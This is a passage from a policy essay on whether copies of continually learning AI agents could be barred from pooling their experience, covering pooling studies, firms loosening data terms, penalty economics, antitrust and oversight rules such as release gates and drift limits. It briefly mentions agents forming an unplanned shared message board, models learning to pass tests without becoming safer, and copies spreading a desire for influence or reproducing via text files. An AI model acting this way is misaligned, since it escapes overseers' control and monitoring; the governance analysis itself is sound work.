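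Averaged over four models, an agent's own notes raised its success rate per step by 7.3 percentage points, and other users' notes added 3.2 more. The agent's own notes therefore accounted for about 70% of the total gain, in a test designed to give pooling notes across users a chance to help. Hu and colleagues then redistributed the same experience among the users. When users had their own experience of the right website for about half of the tasks, the gain from pooling fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When they had it for 99% of the tasks, pooling no longer helped (−0.13).

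In this test, pooling helped mostly where a copy lacked experience of its own. A copy that has processed the same company's invoices for a year may have little to learn from the others, but one that starts a new job or meets a rare fault may learn a lot from them.

Two other studies found larger gains. In *FederatedSkill*, by Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), three copies of the model GLM-5 worked through 20 series of office tasks, such as planning a factory's capacity, and each copy wrote skill files for itself. In the pooled version, the copies also sent their edits to a server, where another AI agent adapted them for each copy. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) compares two agents built on the same model, one that had learned in a team and one that had learned alone. The table gives scores out of 100. The rows for Hu and colleagues show results for Qwen 3.6-27B, and the gains for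 their other three models were mostly smaller.

| Study | Test | Learning alone | With pooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Using websites | 43.1 | 47.2 | +4.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | Deliveries, shops and travel | 26.9 | 29.1 | +2.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding to a user's rules | 66.4 | 69.3 | +2.9 |
| *FederatedSkill* | Office tasks | 37.4 | 45.8 | +8.4 |
| *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* | GAIA | 49.2 | 74.2 | +25.0 |
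| *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* | LoCoBench | 74.4 | 87.2 | +12.8 |

The larger gains may have causes other than shared experience. In *FederatedSkill*, the server's agent helped the pooled copies but not the solitary ones, so some of the pooled copies' gain may come from better editing. The teammates in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* had different roles, so that study did not test identical copies.

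Pooling also made some results worse. When the three clients in *FederatedSkill* used different models, the average gain was 5.8 points, but Kimi K2.5's success rate on auditing a distribution centre fell from 75% to 50%.

None of these experiments was close to the scale that worries supporters of a ban. Yang and colleagues had three clients, and Hu and colleagues had at most 56 users in any test. *SkillClaw* (2026) argues that a single user rarely provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a one-off fix. If so, a fleet of thousands might gain more than these small groups did.

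On the coding test, however, Hu and colleagues got better results from edited stores of 1 to 40 shared notes than from unedited stores of more than 460. That would make violations harder to detect, since a company could discreetly pass on a single page of notes.

All of these studies pooled written lessons. No known published experiment compares pooled with solitary updates to the weights, so we can only guess at the value of Cursor's approach.

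Improving an agent's accuracy on each step by even a few percentage points can make it much more likely to complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task without an error about 60% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so about 74% of the time. Pooling can also save money. In *FederatedSkill*, pooling cut the cost of each solved task by 11% to 37% when the clients used different models and software.

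### Learning or reusing answers?

A good result for memory does not always mean that a system has learned. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) set out to show that their agent had learned. The agent translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and remembers earlier translations. They scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference example from PostgreSQL's documentation.

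Memory raised the score by 0.015 across all test items, but 72% of those items had the same reference example as an item in the training set. On the 103 items that did not, the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple program that copied the reference of the most similar training item scored 0.222, higher than the best AI system's 0.163.

The team repeated the experiment with no references shared between training and testing, and found no clear effect of memory when it weighted each reference equally. Weighting each test item equally still produced a gain, but 88% of it came from 42 items with the same reference. The audit is a good warning against trusting headline figures, but weak evidence that agents in general cannot learn. In the repeat, the agent never produced a translation good enough to enter its memory as a verified example, which left much of its learning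 system without input.

A company that sells AI agents may not care whether a copy has become more skilled or has only been given an old answer, because reusing a solution to a customer's problem saves time either way. But a stock of old answers affects a human bound much less than skills that copies can apply to new problems do. Measured gains may therefore overstate the danger of pooling even when they accurately reflect its commercial value.

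In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a system learns from the pooled experience of very different jobs. They mixed 398 problems of seven kinds, including poker hands, database questions and banking requests, and gave four models the problems one after another. On their scale, 0 means no improvement over the same model without memory, and 1 means a perfect score. With a single history of everything so far, the gain was only 0.015. When another call to the model sorted the problems into groups with separate histories, the gain was 0.222. When that call could also choose the kind of memory for each group, the gain was 0.280, and the cost was 65% to 72% lower than with the single history.

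These figures don't measure solitary learning, because no condition had several agents that each learned alone. They do suggest that a poker player's notes are of little use to a bank clerk, and that a provider has to work out which agents can use which lessons. Patel's idea of one model that combines the lessons of every job would need similar sorting, at least if the lessons stay in text. The sorting seems fairly easy, since an ordinary model did it without special training.

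### Where the pressure comes from

In Patel's interview, Sutskever predicted that once AI can learn jobs quickly and exists in many copies, "there will be a strong force to deploy them". He added that regulation might stop this, and that economies would grow faster in countries with friendlier rules. He was talking about AI that learns on the job in general, which companies could still sell under a ban on pooling as long as each copy learned alone. Only part of the pressure to deploy it would therefore work against the ban. But a country that allowed pooling would keep whatever advantage pooling brings, and other countries would have no easy way to penalise that country for staying out of a treaty.

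Investors have already put money into AI that is meant to learn after release. Sutskever said in the same interview that Safe Superintelligence, whose future system is meant to learn on the job, had raised $3 billion, although it had not yet decided how to make money. Under a ban, investors in such a company would lose the option of combining what the copies had learned, but they would not lose everything.

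Developers who publish their weights add to the pressure on a ban. Hu and colleagues ran their experiments partly on Qwen 3.6-27B and Gemma 4-26B, which anyone can download, and Yang and colleagues published their code. A firm that wants its agents to learn from each other can start with these models and this code without using a regulated provider. Providers that lose customers this way can cite the loss when they argue for repeal.

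The temptation to pool agents' experience may be strongest inside the laboratories, where a company's own agents write its code and run its experiments. The company doesn't need a customer's consent, and it keeps all the benefits. Agents may even start sharing without being told to. Philip and colleagues describe a recent OpenAI test of hacking ability in which separately started agents created a shared message board that nobody had planned. The agents used it to pass findings from one run to another, and achieved things that no single agent could have. Philip and colleagues want to make such sharing deliberate, but they also warn that developers should assess what the combined system can do, not just its parts.

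### How company promises have held

AI companies have already faced a milder temptation, when they decided whether to train on their customers' work. Three of them have recently loosened their terms:

| Company | Earlier position | New position | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Trained on users' chats only with explicit permission, apart from feedback and flagged content | Asks consumers whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions | Business, government, education and API customers |
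| GitHub, April 2026 | Said it would not train on data from any Copilot plan | Trains on individual subscribers' data unless they opt out | Business and Enterprise plans |
| Atlassian, August 2026 | Used an organisation's data to improve only that organisation's service | Uses customers' data to improve its products for everyone | Government bodies, customers under US health-privacy rules, and some financial firms |

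In June 2024, Anthropic promised not to train on users' data without explicit permission and said it had never done so (quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) still described the company's approach as "opt-in". In August 2025, Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and said they could not keep using Claude after that without choosing (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). It also said it would keep chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless a user turns it off.

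GitHub announced the change in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Until then, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), it had clearly stated that it would not train on data from any plan. GitHub defended the change by citing "established industry practices". It had first trained on the work of employees at Microsoft, its parent company, and reported that programmers then accepted more of the model's suggestions in several languages. After seeing these results, it extended the pooling to customers.

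Atlassian, which makes the project-management program Jira, came closest to doing what a ban would forbid. According to its *Data contribution FAQs*, the company previously used data to improve "your organization's experience only". Since 17 August 2026, it has also used the data to improve its products for all customers. Any organisation can refuse to share the text of its pages and tasks, but only those on the most expensive plan can refuse to share what Atlassian calls metadata, which includes common phrases from searches and chats with its AI assistant.

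None of these changes was secret, and none of the companies had promised to keep its old terms forever. These three cases also prove little about companies that didn't change their terms. Still, all three companies moved toward more pooling and said it would improve their products. Anthropic's position changed only 14 months after the statement that Willison quotes. A ban that depended on each company's own terms of service could end with a few weeks' notice.

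### When would breaking a ban pay?

A legal ban would be harder to abandon, but a company might still break it secretly. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell competing AI agents. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits in millions of dollars, before any penalty.

| | B obeys the ban | B pools |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys the ban | A: 1,000; B: 1,000 | A: 600; B: 1,500 |
| A pools | A: 1,500; B: 600 | A: 900; B: 900 |

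A firm that pools alone gets a better product and takes customers from its rival. If both pool, neither has an advantage, and competition and extra costs leave each with $900 million. A firm earns more by pooling whether its rival obeys ($1,500 million instead of $1,000 million) or pools ($900 million instead of $600 million). Both therefore pool, although each would earn more if both obeyed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms should welcome a ban that a regulator can enforce, because each could then obey without losing customers to a rival that pools.

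To deter a firm whose rival obeys, the expected penalty has to exceed the $500 million it would gain each year. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching it in any year, that means

0.2 × penalty > $500 million, so penalty > $2.5 billion

A smaller penalty might still have some effect. A $2 billion penalty gives pooling an expected cost of $400 million a year. Pooling then still pays better than obeying if the rival obeys ($1,100 million against $1,000 million), but not if the rival also pools ($500 million against $600 million). One firm would therefore probably pool while the other obeyed.

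The outcome changes if pooling makes agents so much more useful that the whole market grows. Suppose each firm would earn $1.2 billion if both pooled. Then both would be better off without the ban and would have reason to lobby against it together. Compliance would also depend on trust, because with a penalty of $2.75 billion, each firm would do whatever it expected the other to do. A rumour that one was cheating could be enough to make both pool.

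The most important assumption is the firm's chance of getting caught. A penalty of just over $1 billion would deter the firm if that chance were 50%, but the penalty would have to be more than $25 billion if it were 2%. A 2% chance might be realistic for a company that filters what it pools and gives inspectors little access.

The penalty needed depends just as much on the gain. If pooling earned a firm $50 million a year instead of $500 million, a tenth of the penalty would be enough. The $500 million figure is not absurd for a firm with sales of $20 billion a year, since it is only 2.5% of revenue and the computing for an update is cheap. But nobody has published an estimate of what pooling earns, and the gains in Hu and colleagues' experiments can't be converted into dollars. If those experiments are a guide, the temptation to pool would also fall as copies built up relevant experience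 of their own.

False accusations make deterrence more expensive, because an honest firm faces a penalty too. If q is the yearly chance that the regulator wrongly punishes an honest firm, the condition becomes

(0.2 − q) × penalty > $500 million

At q = 5%, the penalty has to exceed $3.3 billion, and an honest firm would lose about $167 million in an average year. If a regulator acted on every failed change-detection test, it would soon be unprofitable for firms to be honest.

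If a firm that gets caught also has to give up that year's gain, the fine needed to deter it falls to just over $2 billion. An order to delete the model, like those the FTC has issued, could cost the firm more than the fine.

Fines work poorly against small firms. A start-up worth $300 million can't lose $2.5 billion, so its owners might gamble on not getting caught. A legislature could hold executives personally responsible instead, as the RealPage settlement does in part.

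Penalties don't affect a firm beyond the law's reach. If B is in a country without the ban and pools freely, A earns $600 million by obeying, which is $400 million a year less than if both obeyed. A large enough penalty could still make A obey, but A would presumably tell its government about the loss.

### What weakens the temptation

The same changes in company terms also show where customers have resisted. Anthropic and GitHub left business customers out of the changes, and Atlassian gives its largest customers the most control. Large firms have lawyers who read the terms, and some have a professional duty to keep their clients' information confidential. A law firm that pays for an agent to learn its methods may also object if that learning improves a rival's agent. Providers that depend on such customers would lose money if they openly pooled what their agents learn, and much more if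 they were caught doing it in secret.

Customers may object less if a provider removes their secrets and keeps only the general lessons. Atlassian says its common patterns leave out "rare data that may be unique to your organization". Pressure from customers may therefore lead providers to improve their filters rather than pool less.

Providers have their own reasons to be careful about pooling lessons, because a bad lesson shared among copies can harm all their customers at once instead of just one, and the provider may have to compensate every one. Yang and colleagues assumed that all their clients were honest and left it to future work to stop someone from deliberately submitting a harmful skill.

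Sharing can also cause mistakes without bad intentions. When Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, some agents applied them to the wrong person, despite labels and explicit instructions. When notes came from agents' own attempts instead of human demonstrations, step success fell by 5.9 points for agents that shared notes and by 1.5 points for agents that kept their own, although the sharing agents also had more relevant notes to lose.

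Legal alternatives can meet much of the demand. A user who wants an assistant to remember her preferences doesn't need other people's experience. In Hu and colleagues' test with deliveries, shops and travel, access to the user's own preferences brought by far the largest gain. A large company might be satisfied if its agents learned only from each other, though a strict ban would forbid that too.

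Engineers can also meet some of the demand with ordinary repairs. Grynets and colleagues describe four weeks of a separate project in which people tested and approved each change to a migration agent. The share of clearly correct translations rose from 45% to 75%, mostly through repairs to the software around the model.

These alternatives are least useful to a laboratory's own research agents. That work has no outside customers to offend, much of the harm from a bad lesson would fall on the laboratory itself, and the problems are often new to every copy. A ban might therefore hold fairly well among providers of business software but fail inside laboratories, where pooling could speed up AI research.

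### Could companies simply agree not to pool?

If both firms in the example would earn more by obeying the ban, they might try to make a pact without waiting for a legislature. Sutskever thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, perhaps through an agreement, though he did not know how. He also expected fierce competitors to work together more on safety as AI became visibly more powerful.

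In the United States, companies that made such a pact could be sued under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. A promise not to improve a product in a certain way might count as such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

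The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of a secret deal. A pact against pooling would be easier to prove, because to be credible it would need a written definition, audits and penalties. The companies would then have to persuade a court that the pact was lawful.

An appeal to safety might not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A pact on pooling differs in some ways, since the companies could still compete on price and every other aspect of quality. But customers could correctly argue that its purpose was to give them less capable products.

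When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a formal antitrust exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could tell companies which safety talks are acceptable, but it would not stop a customer from suing.

A statute would avoid most of this risk, because companies do not make an agreement with each other by obeying the same law. US courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition between them.

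## Would a narrower rule be easier to define, check and keep?

A ban on all pooling would also outlaw training a new model each year on users' chats, so a legislature might choose a narrower rule. It could forbid pooling only across tenants, let copies share lessons only as text that people can read, or cap how many copies share one pool. It could also limit how far a model may drift from its tested version, or require a release gate, where someone tests and approves each pooled update before copies use it.

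### No pooling across tenants

Under this rule, one customer's copies could learn from each other, but the provider could not use what they learned to improve other customers' copies. Much business software already works this way, including Anthropic's and GitHub's memory products. Customers would keep most of the benefit of memory if Hu and colleagues' results on website tasks apply more widely.

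The narrower rule would mainly burden consumer products. Each subscriber is a separate tenant, so a chatbot company could no longer train on its subscribers' conversations, even with their consent. The rule would also need an exception for bug fixes.

Canary audits suit this rule, though they would miss a provider that pooled only general skills. Inspectors inside the company could also check which programs had opened each tenant's records.

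The human bound would survive for small customers, but not for a tenant as large as the bank with 10,000 agents.

### Shared lessons only as readable text

A text-only rule would keep deployment experience out of the weights but let copies share notes, prompts and skill files. Inspectors could check compliance by fingerprinting the weights and re-running a sample of answers with the logged notes.

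The main argument for text is safety. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, opaque ones. An update is bounded if it can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested, and legible if people can read what the agent learned. If updates are neither, nobody can spot a change of goals by reading a text file, or remove the memories once the agent has drifted too far.

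The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, recommends agents that store memories in plain language, through explicit requests, and let people edit or undo any of them. It also suggests that an early choice of text might last, because developers would build tools around readable notes and use them to find faults, which would make it harder to switch later to learning in the weights.

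People can check only the notes they have time to read. In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, the blogger HunterJay imagines a model that writes about 6,000 words of new memories a day, which he considers a high estimate. At that rate, 10,000 copies would write 60 million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so the provider would need 500 full-time readers to check them all. HunterJay also warns that training models to keep their notes short might make the notes dense and hard to read.

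Long notes take a lot of computation for the copies to read, too. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if a system only adds to its memory and reads all of it every time, the total reading grows with the square of the number of lessons. Suppose each lesson takes 100 tokens and the system reads its whole memory after adding each one. After 1,000 lessons, the memory holds 100,000 tokens, but the system has read about 50 million. Copies sharing a large pool of notes would have to pick out the relevant ones for each task.

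### Are notes enough?

How much a text-only rule restricts depends on how much copies can learn from notes. HunterJay thinks notes are enough for most purposes. The model he describes always keeps short memories in view and writes detailed documentation to look up when needed. When the developer releases a better model, it inherits both. The new model therefore keeps what a copy has learned about a company, and its general ability comes from ordinary training.

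Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, disagrees about what he calls open-ended continual learning, which means inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them. He doubts that language models can do this, but thinks that if they can, they must change their weights to do it. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a developer who trains a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then gives it linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books.

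His reason is that a model writes one token at a time, and for each token its input passes through a fixed number of layers. Concepts in linear algebra build on each other, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. A student's brain changes over weeks of study, so she reads the later chapters with the earlier ones already understood. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to work through all the concepts again for every token. Byrnes regards any notes the model writes as more textbook material that it has to work through in the same way.

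A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to itself, so that its early layers would quickly pick up an insight that had taken many steps to reach, and that reinforcement learning could train it to do this well. He thought that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as all of linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Byrnes also cited reports that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is new, but such reports go out of date quickly.

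The most direct comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), tested eight ways of learning on Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrites the prompt learned the financial task quickly but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. Only one method, which trains the weights using the model's previous version as a teacher, finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

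The results were different when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Rewriting the prompt taught it the most new facts, although its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With the previous version as teacher, that score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Neither text nor weights did better overall. A rewritten prompt is also a much poorer memory than the library of documentation HunterJay has in mind.

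Larger models do learn from text, but not very efficiently. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the available improvement agents achieved by learning from earlier tasks. The best system achieved 25.4% by keeping its full history in context. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, so it apparently lost useful information when it condensed its experience. The benchmark did not test training the weights. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which covers 89 professional roles, the best agent with frozen weights passed 47.7% of the levels, though a pass rate also reflects what the model could already do.

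Training the weights also has drawbacks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models recite a newly trained fact more easily than they use it. But *CLaaS* (2026) reports that on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over to new situations better than learning from context did.

Notes can probably convey most of what a new employee learns about an employer, but there is little evidence on whether they can convey entirely new concepts. Supporters of a text-only rule face a problem either way. If HunterJay is right, copies can pool nearly everything useful in writing, so the rule would burden providers little but also prevent little. If Byrnes is right, the rule would block the deepest kind of pooling, which laboratories would fight hardest to keep.

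### A release gate

A release gate could work like this:

1. The company sends the regulator a fingerprint of the new weights and of any notes that all copies will share.
2. It waits at least 90 days after the last customer session that contributed to them.
3. An auditor tests the update on tasks that the company has never seen.
4. If the update passes, the company releases it and changes nothing until the next release.

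The notes have to go through the gate too, or copies could pool their experience through a shared store every day. The test needs new tasks because a company that knows the tasks in advance can train for them.

This rule is the easiest of the five to check. Inspectors can compare fingerprints, and outsiders can test for changes between releases. The provider has to pay for the tests and wait for every improvement.

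A strict gate can also stop learning altogether. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, simulated a robot that learned ten pushing tasks one after another. An update took effect only if it made the robot better at the new task without making it much worse at the old ones. The versions from before and after each update attempted each test in identical conditions, and Ma and Wu compared two ways of judging the paired results.

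In their worked example, with three comparisons and a tolerance of five percentage points, a standard method needed 4,229 pairs per comparison to confirm that an old skill was intact, even if the update had not affected it at all. The other method counted the pairs in which the two versions got different results, and needed only 117. If an update made a skill five points worse, at least 5% of pairs would reveal it, and the chance of seeing no such pair in 117 is

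0.95^117 ≈ 0.25%

With 2,000 trials per update, the standard method approved none of 256 updates. The better method approved 81, none of which broke the rules. But a robot had a final success rate of 59.6% when the better method screened its updates, while one that practised old tasks alongside new ones, without screening, reached 100%. The number of trials needed also rises with the number of skills to protect and the number of updates. Ten comparisons at the eighth attempt require at least 4,440 trials, compared with 702 for three at the first. The simulation was very simple, but a general AI model has far more than ten skills to protect.

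### Does the gate limit anything?

The main objection to a release gate is that it slows pooling but doesn't limit how much the copies eventually pool. HunterJay notes that if the time between releases shrinks to a day or an hour, releasing new models becomes the same as continual learning. A minimum delay prevents that, but the amount pooled still grows. With a 90-day delay, 10,000 copies that gather 40 working years of experience a day always have 3,600 working years not yet pooled. After one year they have gathered 14,600 and pooled 11,000, or 75%. After ten years they have pooled 97.5% of what they have gathered.

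A delay has more effect if learning compounds. Suppose skill grows at a rate proportional to the skill of the version that gathered the lessons, and the lessons take d years to get through the gate. The growth rate, λ (lambda), then satisfies

λ = k × e^(−λd)

where k is the growth rate with no delay. If skill would double every 12 months without a gate, a three-month delay stretches the doubling time to about 14 months, and a one-year delay stretches it to about 19. These figures are only illustrative, but for any delay, skill eventually passes every limit.

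The objection therefore holds for a gate that only delays updates and checks them for harm. Such a gate gives evaluators and governments time, which may be worth having, but it does not keep copies within human range. To do that, the auditor would have to reject updates that make the model too capable.

### A limit on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested drift bounds in January 2026 because a test result goes out of date as a model learns. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it.

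To write a drift limit, a regulator needs a way to measure distance and a version to measure from. Distance between weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to what the model can do, so the regulator would have to compare scores on a wide range of tasks. Copies should have access to their shared notes during these tests, since the notes may contain much of what they have learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that evaluators will find it hard to imitate months of real memories before release.

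The choice of which version to compare against matters just as much. Ma and Wu describe a skill whose success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version is only four points worse than the original, so checking for harm by comparing it with the original would miss the collapse. Ma and Wu therefore switch to a better version for comparison after each proven improvement. But if a regulator raised a ceiling on ability in the same way, the model could keep improving a few points at a time indefinitely. The ceiling has to stay fixed at the original version, even if the minimum standard rises.

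A drift limit with a fixed ceiling preserves much of the original aim on the tested tasks. But it restricts the provider heavily, because gains from every source count toward the limit.

The Oxford initiative made three other suggestions:

- Update logs would record what a model learned from deployment. If they also recorded which tenant each lesson came from, they could help enforce any of the five rules.
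- Compartmentalisation would separate stable parts of a model, which produce its safe behaviour, from parts that learn. In present models, the same weights do both jobs. A developer could freeze them and train only an adapter, but the adapter might still change how the whole model behaves.
- Continuous certification would replace one-time approval with constant monitoring by regulators. The risk is that a model also learns from the tests, and gets better at passing them without getting safer.

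The initiative says that none of its proposals is fully developed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also suggests monitoring after deployment, but says much will depend on how developers implement continual learning.

### A cap on the size of a pool

A cap limits the amount of shared experience directly. If a pool were limited to 20 copies, the size of a close team, and they worked around the clock, they would gather 175,200 hours of experience a year, or about 88 working years. A cap on hours would be more reliable. A pool capped at 40,000 hours a year could gather only as much experience as 20 full-time employees, however many copies it contained.

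Lessons must also stay in their pool. A copy that belonged to two pools could carry lessons between them, and a chain of such copies could connect thousands. The rule would therefore have to limit each copy to one pool and bar the developer from training a successor on records from all the pools. Inspectors could check a memory store by counting the sessions that wrote to it. To check weights, they would need complete training records, which are much harder to verify.

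A bank with 10,000 agents would need 500 pools of 20, and might make the same discovery 500 times. But Yang and colleagues' experiment with three copies suggests that even small pools can be useful.

A cap would also limit how far mistakes and bad values could spread. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that shared memory would let values spread directly from copy to copy. A desire for lasting influence might spread especially well, because a copy that had it would have a reason to write notes that made other copies want it too. With a cap, that desire would reach at most 20 copies through the pool. Readable notes would make it easier to notice, but files are also easy to copy, so an agent that had stored everything it learned as text could reproduce itself elsewhere without stealing any weights.

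### The five rules compared

| Rule | Best evidence of compliance | Main cost to the provider | Main gap | What survives of the human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling across tenants | Canary audits; records of who opened which data | No training on consumers' chats | Large tenants; filtered skills | Much for small customers, little for large ones |
| Readable text only | Fingerprints of weights; re-run answers | Long notes; perhaps weaker learning | More text than people can read | Little if notes are enough, more if they are not |
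| Release gate | Fingerprints; fresh tests; change detection | Delay and testing | No limit on the total | Extra time |
| Drift limit | Tests against a fixed version | Gains from every source count | Skills outside the tests | Much, on the tested tasks |
| Cap on pool size | Logs of memory stores; training records | Repeated discoveries | Lessons carried between pools | Most, if pools stay separate |

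A legislature could combine rules, but some combinations work badly. If it capped each pool but also let developers train a new model on all the pools once a year, each new model would combine the experience that the cap had kept separate.

### Learners that stay inside the company

Any of these rules could miss the riskiest systems if it covered only products for customers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies are somewhat unlikely to sell agents with unbounded, opaque updates, especially if readable notes are enough to automate most office work. Companies might instead limit such agents to internal use and a few trusted partners, and sell only tested snapshots.

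That forecast assumes that regulators will tolerate a large gap between internal and public systems, and that competitors won't force companies to release the riskier kind. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* warns that agents that learn only through text might lose out to agents that learn in other ways. Developers of open models may release unbounded learners anyway, and commercial laboratories might follow if those proved much more capable.

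Experts don't agree on how soon this will matter. In the small survey in *Perspectives on continual learning*, five of seven AI safety researchers thought continually learning agents probably wouldn't be widespread within three years. But four of six thought the first AI able to do most jobs would probably be such an agent.

A legislature could apply the same rules to a company's own agents, but the rules would be much more restrictive there. If a laboratory ran 10,000 research agents as one pool with a cap of 40,000 combined hours a year, it would use up its allowance in the first four hours.
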